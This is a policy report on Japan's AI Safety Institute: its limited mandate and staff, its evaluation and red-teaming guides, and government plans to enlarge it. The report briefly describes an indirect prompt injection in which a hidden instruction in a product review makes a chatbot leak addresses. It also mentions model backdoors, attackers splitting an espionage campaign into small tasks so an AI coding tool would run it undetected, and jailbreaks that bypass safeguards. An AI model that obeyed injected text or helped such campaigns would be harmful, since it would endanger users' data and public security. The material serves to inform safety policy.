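# Japan's Plan to Expand Its AI Safety Institute

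## The institute from its founding in 2024 to late 2025

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a small public body that studies how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety and writes guidance for the companies that build and sell them. Japan founded it in February 2024, after Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes. In December 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, the prime minister and the country's first national AI plan all called for a much larger institute. They did so mostly because of J-AISI's first two years, when it had a narrow mandate, about 30 people and no legal powers.

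### Origins

An AI safety institute is a technical body, usually inside or close to a government, that studies the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to measure them. Some institutes also test AI models themselves, so that a government does not have to rely on developers' claims.

Japan came to the idea of an AI safety institute through diplomacy. In May 2023, while it held the G7 presidency, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). By October the G7 countries had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The code is voluntary, as J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explains.

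In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley and announced there an institute that would evaluate advanced models independently of commercial pressure. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, took part online, and the following month he told the AI Strategy Council, a government panel, that Japan would found an institute too. The Japanese institute opened on 14 February 2024, less than two months later.

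### Mandate and limits

METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a press release from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, listed three main duties and marked them as provisional. J-AISI was to research criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety, examine methods for carrying out such evaluations, and work with its foreign counterparts. (Evaluation here means testing an AI model to measure what it can do, what harm it could enable and how well its safeguards hold.)

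The fuller founding document is *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), on the institute's future activities, from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Japan's ministries. Under the institute's first duty, it listed surveys of standards, checking tools, techniques against disinformation, and the links between AI and cybersecurity. It also included the "examination" of a test environment for AI. That cautious word recurs throughout the mandate, under which J-AISI was to study how AI might be tested but not yet to test it.

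J-AISI described itself in *AIの戦略を支えるAIセーフティ* (2024), a slide deck from that November, as an organisation that does not carry out its own research and development. Kenji Hiramoto (平本, 2024), the institute's secretary general, stated on the title slide of *AIと規制について*, a talk on AI and regulation, that J-AISI is not a department in charge of regulation.

The founding documents do not give J-AISI the power to demand access to a model or to delay or block its release. Developers that give the institute access do so voluntarily. On 29 October 2025, it signed its first cooperation memorandum with a foreign developer, the American company Anthropic. The main terms cover sharing information and good practice on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and discussing trends in the field. They do not include a right to examine models before release.

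### A secretariat inside another agency

J-AISI's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-affiliated agency that METI and the Digital Agency jointly oversee. J-AISI is not a separate legal body. It began with five teams, for planning, technology, frameworks, standards and security, and later added a sixth for the practical use of AI.

The director, Akiko Murakami, worked as a researcher at IBM Japan from 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025), an English overview published by the institute, lists her as a current executive of Sompo Japan and, since 2025, as group chief data officer of its parent company. Hiramoto also has a second job, as head of the IPA centre that houses the secretariat.

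Two committees oversee the institute's work. A liaison council of ministries and agencies sets government policy on AI safety, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. It planned to meet two or three times a year. A steering committee, which Murakami chairs, decides on projects and planned to meet monthly. Ten ministries and agencies took part at the launch, and twelve were taking part by April 2025.

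Five partner bodies supply most of the research expertise: IPA itself, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII), and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Under the founding plan, the partners would register their relevant projects with J-AISI, which would then present them to the public as J-AISI work. This gave the new institute research to present using few resources of its own, but much of the expertise behind that research belonged to other organisations.

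### What the AI Act adds

Parliament passed Japan's AI Act on 28 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, and the law came fully into force on 1 September. It is unrelated to the EU law of the same name and works quite differently. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), places most of the duties on the government. The government must issue guidelines in line with international norms (Article 13), analyse cases where the misuse of AI has infringed citizens' rights, and give guidance and advice based on that analysis (Article 16). It must also adopt a national AI plan (Article 18), which a new headquarters under the prime minister drafts.

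Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, reads Article 16 as allowing the government to publicly name companies that violate their obligations. The article lists guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures", but does not mention naming companies. Article 25 allows the headquarters to request cooperation from companies where it finds this particularly necessary.

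The Act never mentions J-AISI, so it gives the institute no legal basis or powers. The Act's duty to cooperate requires companies to cooperate with government measures in general. J-AISI's standing comes from policy documents, chiefly the government's yearly innovation strategy, which in 2024 made it the central institution for AI safety in Japan. A later government could change that standing without going to parliament.

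### Staff and money

The institute had 31 people, including some who also held posts at IPA or RIKEN, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a January 2026 slide deck on strengthening J-AISI. J-AISI's own *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026) reports that 20 people worked there full time and that the total passed 30 only when staff shared with IPA were included. Twelve ministries and agencies helped steer the institute, but only three had lent it employees.

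The Cabinet Office's slide deck gives only one funding figure, 380 million yen from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. At the deck's exchange rate, this is about 2.5 million dollars, a quarter of what it reports for the American institute in 2024. A supplementary budget is extra spending that parliament approves during a fiscal year, and it does not continue automatically. An institute that depends on this kind of funding will find it hard to offer permanent jobs.

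METI's *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025) is the plan for a J-AISI project under the same supplementary budget, though it states no amount. The project was to survey other countries' policies and tools, and to collect evaluation methods from AI projects that several ministries were running in fields such as disaster prevention, infrastructure and health care. IPA would choose companies by open call to carry out parts of the surveys and help extract the methods.

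### The two guides

J-AISI mostly used these resources to write documents. It compared the terminology of Japan's AI guidelines for business and the American risk management framework and found no large differences in how they use their main terms. It later published a guidebook on data quality and a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems. Its best-known publications are two guides from September 2024. One explains what to evaluate, and the other explains how to do red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

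Both are voluntary references, which fits Japan's general preference for guidelines over binding rules. They are for managers at companies that develop or provide AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both cover only effects on a system's own users, not wider effects on society.

The Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety sets out ten things to check:

- control of harmful output
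- prevention of false information and of manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness against unexpected input
- data quality
- verifiability

For each, the guide describes what a company should achieve. On false information, for instance, the system should have a mechanism to check facts before it answers, and should not steer the user's decisions. The company's own managers normally do the evaluation and repeat it at suitable points as the system moves from development into use. J-AISI also recommends using experts from outside the project or company where an independent view would help.

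The Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety is more procedural, with 15 steps in three stages. In the first, the company forms a red team, sets a budget, prepares a test environment and agrees on whom to alert if something breaks. In the second, the team writes risk scenarios, turns them into concrete attacks, carries them out and keeps a record. In the third, it analyses and reports the results, then draws up improvements that someone must later follow up. The first round should come before release, with further rounds afterwards as needed.

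Suppose a retailer wants to launch a chatbot that answers questions and can look up customers' orders. Under the first guide, its development manager would ask whether the system protects order records as their sensitivity requires (privacy), and whether a manipulated input could make it leak them (security). Under the second, the red team would list the order records as an asset to protect and write down the risk that a stranger obtains a customer's home address. To make this happen, the team might hide an instruction in a product review that the chatbot will read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. It would try the attack on a copy of the system, record what happened, report the result to the developers, and check their fix.

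A company using the guides still has to turn each perspective into specific test questions and data. J-AISI acknowledged in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that this takes expertise and trial and error, which had held back the spread of safety evaluation. In March 2025 it revised both guides, adding material on systems that handle images and other media, as well as detailed red-teaming procedures from a trial on a prototype. In September 2025 it released a free software tool based on the guides.

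### The Cabinet Office's verdict

The harshest published judgement of this record comes from the Cabinet Office, which wrote in its January 2026 deck that J-AISI, short of people and money, had produced only safety guides for companies. It said that J-AISI, unlike its counterparts in other leading countries, lacked the research resources and organisation for technical evaluation, and so had been unable to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. Those counterparts had dedicated test facilities and computing power, and they examined frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release.

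The Cabinet Office also said bluntly that J-AISI had not become the "command centre" for Japan's national research institutes, which had expertise in AI safety, and merely used what they produced. It gave two examples. NII had built a dataset for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and others had developed, under contract, a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful information, and J-AISI also published that under its own name.

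The last criticism, on national security, is that J-AISI did not analyse whether a model might malfunction by design or try to steer its users' opinions, or look for backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system or hidden behaviour that someone could trigger later. The retailer in the example above would learn little from the guides about these risks, which matter more to a government that has to decide whether to trust a foreign model.

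The Cabinet Office repeated the assessment in April 2026, in nearly the same words but a different order, in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute. The January version gave the shortage of staff and money as the reason J-AISI wrote only guides, while the April draft presented it as the background to all the failings on the list.

The central finding seems right. J-AISI's own slides from 2024 had already ruled out in-house research and development, and 20 full-time staff could not have done much of it anyway. But there are reasons to discount some of the criticism. Both decks argue for a larger institute, and a bleak account of the present one helps that argument. Describing its work as "only" guides is also too strong, since the January deck credits J-AISI with leading joint tests among the international network of institutes. More importantly, the Cabinet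 Office was judging J-AISI on a job its 2024 mandate had not given it. The founding plan, which the Cabinet Office had presented with IPA, included publishing partners' work under the J-AISI name.

J-AISI came closest to answering in a short passage of its status report of 31 March 2026, though it did not present the passage as a reply. It does not dispute that it is small, but it places more emphasis than the Cabinet Office did on how the government set it up. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies work under different information-management policies and computer environments, with several layers of governance above them, and says this makes it hard to respond quickly and flexibly. It adds that AI specialists are scarce everywhere and that restrictions on civil servants' pay and conditions make them harder to recruit. If J-AISI is right, more money and more secondments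 (temporary postings from ministries and agencies) would solve only part of the problem.

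## The December 2025 proposals and the British benchmark

The government was already planning to strengthen J-AISI in September 2025, but it gave no staffing figure until December. Then, within two weeks, the government promised to roughly double the staff immediately, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) asked for 60 people, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200. All three used Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, as their benchmark.

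### How the staffing promise entered the plan

The Cabinet Office drafted the national AI plan, the first Basic Plan, with advice from an expert panel that first met on 19 September 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline from that month, *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*, covered J-AISI in one line in a list of example measures: a "fundamental strengthening" of the institute, including a new function for evaluating the "appropriateness" of AI models. Appropriateness is the plan's umbrella term for qualities such as transparency, fairness and safety.

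In November the Cabinet Office moved J-AISI into the main text and explained the purpose of its work. The outline it sent to the AI Strategic Headquarters, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, proposed that a stronger J-AISI carry out technical evaluations of AI models. The government would use the results to establish what risks AI was causing in practice, and would then take "necessary measures". The outline also said that evaluation should go beyond safety, and it put the Cabinet Office in the lead, with METI and other ministries. A parallel version, *人工知能基本計画骨子*, has the same wording on J-AISI. The public sent 603 comments on the outline during a week-long comment period in late November.

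By 8 December the Cabinet Office had turned the outline into a full draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）*. The draft added security measures to the work that J-AISI was to lead, and made strengthening the institute a task for the whole government. It still did not give a staffing figure or mention Britain.

The earliest public call for doubling seems to have come from J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, who sits on the expert panel. According to the minutes of the panel's third meeting on 5 December, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回）議事概要* (2025), she said that J-AISI had too few people and too little money by international standards, and that doubling should be the goal. She added that such fast growth would test the institute's ability to adapt. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, also wanted the government to look at other countries when it set the institute's staff and budget.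 The panel left the final wording of the plan to its chair, Yutaka Matsuo.

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), published on 12 December, quoted the draft plan as calling for J-AISI to expand "immediately" to about twice its staff of roughly 30. The LDP's digital policy headquarters had discussed the draft on 10 December, so the promise to double staff probably entered the text between 5 and 10 December. Murakami's request may have prompted it, though ministries or LDP politicians could have pressed for the same thing in private. The LDP's emergency proposal cannot be the origin, because it came out a week after the press report.

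The staffing promise was also unusual because it was almost the only part of the plan with a number attached. Some people at a meeting of the expert panel had asked for numerical targets for how many citizens use AI and how much Japan invests in it. Asia News Network reported that the government refused because it considered such targets premature.

The panel agreed less about what the extra people should do. Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, welcomed a larger J-AISI but also wanted a separate specialist body inside government to monitor progress on AI and act as a think tank. Murakami argued against creating any new organisation while experts were so scarce. She wanted the government to define J-AISI's role first, and to have it work across all ministries without duplicating their existing work. The plan included the doubling she wanted but did not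 settle what J-AISI's role should be.

### The text of 19 and 23 December

The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. Under the Japanese draft that went to the AI Strategic Headquarters four days earlier, also titled *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the government would strengthen J-AISI using the scale of UK AISI, "one of the world's leading" institutes, as its benchmark. It would immediately expand J-AISI's staff to about twice the current level. A footnote gives UK AISI's scale as "about 200 or more" people in September 2025 and an initial budget of 100 million pounds, or about 20 billion yen.

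The English version of the adopted text, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), is a provisional translation that refers readers to the original for accuracy. It keeps the doubling and the word "immediately", but drops "or more" from UK AISI's size, giving it as "approximately 200 personnel". It also calls J-AISI the "national AI safety and evaluation functions", whereas the Japanese draft names the institute.

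These differences are small. The word "scale" (*kibo*), which appears in both languages, matters more. The government chose Britain as a measure of size, so the footnote lists staff and funding. It does not mention UK AISI's methods, its access to models or its place in government. The plan also does not require J-AISI to test models before release.

In a separate chapter on developing AI, the plan gives the Cabinet Office and three ministries the job of building evaluation platforms and testbeds (controlled environments for trying out AI systems), without naming J-AISI. Even if its staff doubles, J-AISI could still depend on other bodies for the facilities it needs.

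The plan's reasons for the expansion are partly economic. The plan mainly aims to get a hesitant country to use AI, and the government saw public anxiety as an obstacle. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) described the staff increase as a measure to dispel public concerns. This gives J-AISI a stronger political position than a purely precautionary body might have in Japan, but it also creates an awkward incentive, because bad test results will be unwelcome if the purpose of testing is to reassure people.

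### The LDP's five requests

The Liberal Democratic Party had been writing AI strategies since April 2023. Its second, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), came out two months after J-AISI opened and set out strategies for competitiveness and safety. The safety chapter covered governance, false information produced with generative AI, copyright and "further efforts" to make AI safe.

The Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an "emergency proposal" on strengthening J-AISI, was much narrower and fits on about a page. It came on 19 December 2025 from the party's AI and web3 subcommittee and its parent body, the digital policy headquarters, which had discussed the draft plan nine days earlier. Parts of it closely follow the draft plan, including a passage on evaluating "broad appropriateness" and taking security measures. The new material is in its two aims and the practical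 requests that follow them.

The first aim is for the world's AI developers to commission (*itaku*) J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before announcement or release. J-AISI would at first do this with other public agencies and private organisations, and later build the technical capacity and research base to do it alone. Meanwhile, it should sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers. Commissioning leaves the decision to the developer, and the subcommittee did not ask for a law that would oblige companies to submit their models.

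The second aim is to evaluate cybersecurity better, so that Japan can deal with AI-driven attacks and use AI in its defence. The subcommittee wanted J-AISI to hire security specialists and work with its foreign counterparts. In November, Anthropic had reported an AI-driven attack in which a Chinese state-backed group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to run most of an espionage campaign. In a January 2026 summary for officials, the Cabinet Office said humans had done 10 to 20 per cent of the work. The attackers had split the operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses and checking stolen passwords, which made the misuse hard to detect.

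To reach these aims, the subcommittee made five requests:

1. The government should improve J-AISI's staffing in both quality and quantity, with UK AISI as the benchmark. As a first step, it should use the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to move quickly from 30 people towards 60.
2. Every ministry should second staff to J-AISI, and those that handle digital policy should send several people each.
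3. J-AISI should be able to hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, with higher and more flexible salaries than civil servants receive.
4. The Cabinet Office should become jointly responsible for J-AISI's work. It and METI should provide stable operating grants, the yearly payments by which ministries fund a government-affiliated agency.
5. The government should consider hosting an AI summit in Japan at an early date.

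The request for 60 people added little to the existing plan to double a staff of about 30. The third and fourth requests would change more. Competitive salaries could bring in people who know how to test a frontier model, and a yearly grant would let J-AISI offer them lasting jobs. Both requests are also harder to carry out. J-AISI is part of IPA, so IPA would have to change its pay rules, and joint responsibility for the Cabinet Office would probably need a change in the law.

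The second request could work against the first aim. The subcommittee justified secondments partly as training, because every ministry needs its own experts in AI safety and security. Officials who train at J-AISI and then return to their ministries would spread knowledge through the government, but they would fill places without giving the institute lasting technical skill. Ministries could supply another 30 people fairly quickly this way, and J-AISI might be little better at testing models afterwards.

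The summit request was mainly diplomatic and has the least to do with J-AISI's capacity. The party wanted to build an international network around J-AISI, including countries of the Global South, and to promote Japan's idea of "trustworthy AI". The Cabinet Office later noted that at each of the first three AI summits, Japan's most senior representative in person was a parliamentary vice-minister, while several other countries sent a head of government to at least one. Switzerland had already claimed the 2027 summit, so in January 2026 the Japanese government was considering 2028 or later.

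### Double, 60 and 200

Takaichi gave her instruction on 19 December, the same day as the LDP proposal, at the AI Strategic Headquarters meeting that considered the draft plan. Citing growing anxiety about AI safety, she told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, to bring together people from all ministries, industry and academia. They were to aim for "a 200-person organisation on a par with Britain" and make every effort on AI security, according to the Cabinet Office.

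| Who | Figure | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, 23 December | About twice the current level, or roughly 60 | At once | Cabinet decision on a plan that the AI Act requires |
| LDP subcommittee, 19 December | 60 | As soon as possible, starting with the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | Request from the ruling party |
| Prime minister, 19 December | 200 | None | Instruction to two ministers |

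The Cabinet's figure and the LDP's are practically the same, while the prime minister's is more than three times as high. The lower figures can reasonably be read as a first step toward the higher one, but no document from that month explains how Japan would get from one to the other. The Cabinet adopted the plan four days after Takaichi spoke and did not add her target to it. The adopted text mentions 200 only as the size of the British institute.

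Takaichi set dates for other measures in the same speech. More than 100,000 government employees were to have access to Gennai, the government's own AI platform, from May 2026, and Onoda was to expand the Basic Plan by the summer. She gave a target size for J-AISI but no date for reaching it, so ministers could easily endorse the instruction, but it would be difficult to hold them to it. Still, a prime minister's instruction to named ministers carries weight in the Japanese government, and officials could cite it when they asked for money.

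Nobody defined who counts as staff in any of the three figures. Since the existing total of about 30 included shared staff, the government could reach 60 by adding 30 people who also work elsewhere. If it doubled only the 20 full-time staff, it would reach 40. The LDP came closest to a definition by mentioning full-time staff based at the institute in its fourth request, but it did not specify how many of the 60 they should be.

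### What the British benchmark measures

Britain is a sensible benchmark for Japan. At the panel meeting on 5 December, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka advised against measuring Japan's AI policy against that of the United States or China, and he thought Britain, Germany, France and South Korea were more realistic comparisons. He was speaking about indicators for AI policy in general, but the point applies well to safety institutes, since Britain has one of the largest.

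The Cabinet Office's January 2026 slides on J-AISI give the fullest Japanese account of UK AISI. As of September 2025, the British institute had at least about 200 people, including 90 specialists, and aimed to reach 300. It had recruited professors and former Google and OpenAI employees, and had privileged access to leading AI models and priority access to computing power. Unlike J-AISI, it belonged directly to a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

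These details make the benchmark more demanding than it appears in the plan's footnote. Specialists made up at most 45 per cent of UK AISI's staff, so an institute of 200 with the same mix would need up to 90 specialists, three times J-AISI's entire staff in 2025. The British institute was also growing. If Japan eventually reached 200 staff and Britain reached 300, Japan would only have matched the British institute's size in September 2025.

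The budget comparison is weaker. UK AISI's initial budget of 100 million pounds is about 50 times what J-AISI received from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, but the Japanese figure covers only a single round of extra spending, so the ratio does not measure how much more Britain spends each year. For planning purposes, the government would have done better to cite UK AISI's annual budget, which a stable operating grant would have to match.

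Comparing the two institutes by headcount may also make Japan look weaker than it is, because J-AISI's staff total excludes most of the researchers at its five partner bodies. But J-AISI does not direct those researchers' work. A team inside one ministry can choose its own research and move its staff onto a new model when it arrives, whereas J-AISI would have to negotiate with its partners.

### Size and access

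UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of model testing in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute found that developers' safeguards were improving, although its testers could still bypass them in every system they examined. The testers also measured how long it took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of bypassing a model's safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy and guiding work with developers among the report's purposes.

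This is close to what the LDP wanted from J-AISI, but size alone did not make it possible. The UK government described its institute in the policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model before release, so it relies on developers' consent, as J-AISI does. Developers have some reason to consent, since expert testers can find weaknesses that a company would rather fix before the public discovers them. That reason depends on the testers' skill, which is the best argument for building up J-AISI's technical staff before expecting much access.

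The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complicates the argument for more staff. The Cabinet Office's comparison gives it about 30 people in 2024, roughly as many as J-AISI, and a target of 80. Yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The comparison is not entirely fair to Japan, because the American institute is part of an established standards agency and the leading developers are American companies. Still, the American example shows that a government can obtain early access with a team much smaller than 200.

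Japan therefore has to give foreign developers a reason to undergo another round of tests on top of those in Britain and the United States. The most plausible reason is knowledge that the other institutes lack. The first Basic Plan includes evaluation that accounts for Japan's culture and customs, and a Japanese institute should be better able than a British one to find failures that appear only in Japanese. A team of 60 could do useful work on that, though it would be a more limited achievement than becoming the place where the world's developers send their models before release.

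Using Britain as the benchmark also implies a focus on security, which the plan adopts only in part. UK AISI shifted its emphasis towards security when it changed its name in February 2025. Its work includes the use of AI in cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime, and it works with Britain's defence laboratory. Takaichi's instruction, which stressed AI security, fits that model, but the plan widens J-AISI's work to cover appropriateness in general as well as security. Masaya Mori, the chief AI officer of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, illustrated this range when he told the expert panel that a stronger J-AISI should help protect privacy and copyright as well as respond to cyberattacks.

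Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI, supported a broad role at the same meeting but warned against giving the institute every function. He wanted a basic discussion of which ones it should have. His caution seems justified, because in December 2025 the Japanese government was proposing to cover a wider field with about 60 people, while Britain already had far more than that when it concentrated its institute more on security.

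## Money, staff and legal status since January 2026

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget included 8.8 billion yen to expand J-AISI, and the Cabinet Office was due to pass the money on by the end of January 2026. Hiring, new pay rules and the legal change that the LDP wanted take longer, but they will determine whether J-AISI can stay large once the extra money runs out.

### What the 8.8 billion yen buys

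The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to develop its own evaluation tools and to analyse the AI used in Japan for security as well as safety. This requires evaluation methods, a dedicated test environment and computing power. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office listed four specific uses for the money:

- methods for evaluating AI, mainly for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, which J-AISI would pass on to companies
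- safety guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps on their own) and a tool for checking appropriateness
- research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, with guidelines and preparation for international standards
- a study on evaluating frontier models, AI agents and AI-controlled machines in advance, including steps towards a dedicated test environment

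The last item covers a study and some preparation, which is more modest than the overall aim. It does not commit J-AISI to having a working test facility by any date.

In January 2026 the list had a fifth item, for updating J-AISI's existing work and responding to AI-driven cyberattacks. J-AISI was also going to do the robot research with AIST, one of its partner institutes. By March the Cabinet Office had dropped the fifth item and planned to commission the robot research from AIST, so part of the 8.8 billion yen will pay for work at another institute.

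None of the Cabinet Office's slide decks from January, March and April divides the total among these uses, so they do not show, for example, how much J-AISI can spend on computing or how much AIST will receive.

The Cabinet Office held the budget but does not oversee IPA, so it scheduled a transfer to METI for 30 January, and METI was to pass the money on to IPA. METI wrote its plan for the funds that month under BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme for putting research results into practical use.

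### Why the sum is hard to compare

The new money is about 23 times the 380 million yen J-AISI received from the previous year's supplementary budget, and about 44 per cent of the roughly 20 billion yen that the Cabinet Office cites as UK AISI's initial budget. Both ratios make J-AISI look better funded than it is.

The first comparison is between two rounds of one-off spending. The second is between a one-off payment and a start-up budget, and some of the Japanese money is for research that J-AISI will not do itself. Neither comparison shows what J-AISI can spend in an ordinary year, when most of its costs would be salaries and computing.

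If J-AISI hired 30 researchers at a full annual cost of 20 million yen each, they would cost 600 million yen a year, or about 7 per cent of the 8.8 billion yen. The supplementary budget could easily cover their first year, but it would give J-AISI no basis for promising to employ them for five years. One-off money is better suited to buying equipment, though even a test environment needs electricity, maintenance and new hardware after the first purchase.

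Running costs belong in the regular budget. AI spending in that budget rose from 196.9 billion yen to 502.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's overview, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, but most of the increase was for other purposes. More than three-quarters of the new total, 387.3 billion yen, is for a single METI project to develop a general-purpose model for robots and other machines. All but about 3 billion yen of the total is for developing and using AI.

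J-AISI does appear in the request for that budget, which ministries prepared before the December proposals. The Cabinet Office requested what appears to be 680 million yen for a new project in which J-AISI and other bodies would help make the use of AI agents secure. Even if granted in full, the money would fund a project shared by several organisations, not J-AISI's core budget.

In October 2026 the British government announced another 120 million pounds for UK AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's slides, this is about 24 billion yen, nearly three times J-AISI's total of 8.8 billion yen.

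### Researchers, pay and borrowed officials

To double its staff, J-AISI is hiring AI specialists, mainly researchers, and the Cabinet Office is asking ministries to lend it officials.

In early 2026 the Cabinet Office gave METI and IPA the short-term task of adjusting IPA's salary system and other rules so that J-AISI could offer high and flexible annual salaries. It did not give a salary range or a date for the new rules to take effect.

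The secondments are better documented. The Cabinet Office began asking ministries for people in mid-February and wanted them to arrive between April and July 2026, for one to two years. It expected mostly mid-level officials, below the rank of division director, but was willing to take anyone who could do the work. The provisional total was 13:

| People | Duties |
|---|---|
| 5 | Guidelines for evaluating AI in fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; a possible certification scheme |
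| 3 | Running the institute, including planning, contracts, accounts, personnel and dealings with ministries and companies |
| 3 | AI security and national security |
| 1 | Cooperation with foreign institutes |
| 1 | Surveys of how people use AI, including improper development and use |

With 13 secondees, J-AISI would still have to find about 17 more people elsewhere to grow from 30 to 60, even if nobody left. The secondees' listed duties don't include testing models, so that work falls mainly to the researchers J-AISI hires. The administrators could still be valuable, because an institute with about 20 full-time staff suddenly had billions of yen to spend and needed people to draw up and supervise the contracts. The Cabinet Office gave this need as one reason for the secondments.

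The short terms are a bigger weakness, because officials who arrived on schedule would leave between spring 2027 and summer 2028, and J-AISI would need to replace them to stay the same size.

Retention also came up in a working group that advised on revising the Basic Plan. In an April 2026 paper, the Cabinet Office recorded the view that companies train AI specialists only to lose them to better-paying companies, so the field needs proper career paths. The comment was about companies, but the problem is probably worse for J-AISI, which has been recruiting under public-sector pay restrictions.

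The working group discussed bringing together people and budgets now spread across several organisations, with J-AISI at the centre. One participant stressed that this did not mean moving everything into J-AISI, and suggested that partnerships with companies could also help it find staff. Others wanted J-AISI to set priorities, because even a larger institute could not do everything at once. The partner institutes wanted a regular forum to speak frankly, and another commenter wanted to preserve the variety of their research.

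The Cabinet Office proposed making J-AISI a place where researchers could easily contribute and advance their careers by doing so. It would build a research community with the partner institutes, map their existing work and have J-AISI look at the gaps. It would revise the partnership agreements if necessary.

This approach makes sense for an institute that cannot match the salaries of leading AI companies. A researcher might accept lower pay for a few years in return for early access to new models, publications and a secure post to go back to. But J-AISI needs developers' cooperation to offer early access, and its partners' cooperation to offer a secure post.

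### The roadmap to 100 people

The Cabinet Office presented its draft plan for strengthening J-AISI to officials from across the government on 7 April 2026. Its roadmap has two periods, ending in fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028, and lists two staffing levels, 60 and 100. Presumably, J-AISI should have 60 people by March 2027 and 100 by March 2029.

In the first Basic Plan, the Cabinet promised to double the staff "immediately", but the roadmap allows about fifteen months from the plan's adoption. The longer timeline is probably more realistic, because IPA had to change its pay rules and ministries had to find people to send.

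The roadmap also stops at 100 people, half of the prime minister's target of 200. After the initial doubling, J-AISI would grow by about 20 people a year. At that pace, it would reach 200 in March 2034. The Cabinet Office did not withdraw the target, and it quoted the prime minister's instruction in the same slide deck.

A target of 100 may still be the more useful one. Meeting it would give J-AISI more people than the 90 specialists the Cabinet Office counted at UK AISI in September 2025, although many of J-AISI's 100 would be administrators and guideline writers. Neither the roadmap nor the December proposals specify how many would be full-time technical staff.

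### Why the Cabinet Office needs a change in the law

The LDP wanted the Cabinet Office to become jointly responsible for J-AISI's work, but the Cabinet Office said in January and April that this would require a change in the law. It did not explain why, but the reason is almost certainly IPA's status. Each agency of this kind has its own founding law, which determines the ministers who set its goals and approve its plans. The Cabinet Office is not one of IPA's supervisors, and it cannot become one just by agreeing with METI.

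As a joint supervisor, the Cabinet Office could help set IPA's goals for J-AISI. It could also seek an operating grant for the institute in its own yearly budget, so it would no longer need to send the money through METI.

But the new law would not guarantee a specific amount, because the government would still decide the grant each year. METI already oversees IPA and could support J-AISI through IPA's existing grant without waiting for parliament. The main argument for joint responsibility is therefore political, because the office that wants a larger institute would also have to find money for it instead of relying on a ministry with many other priorities.

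J-AISI already finds that its layers of governance slow it down, and a third supervisor for IPA could make this worse unless the three supervisors agreed on who decides what. The change would not by itself give J-AISI powers over AI developers.

In January the Cabinet Office treated the legal change and stable funding as medium- to long-term work. By April it wanted to examine both before the end of spring. That deadline was for studying the options, not for sending a bill to parliament.

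### What the LDP asked for in May

The LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee returned to the subject on 19 May 2026 in the party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper on rebuilding the country around AI. The subcommittee called J-AISI the technical core of AI policy and asked the Cabinet Office to work with METI and other ministries on the December requests about staff, secondments, pay and funding.

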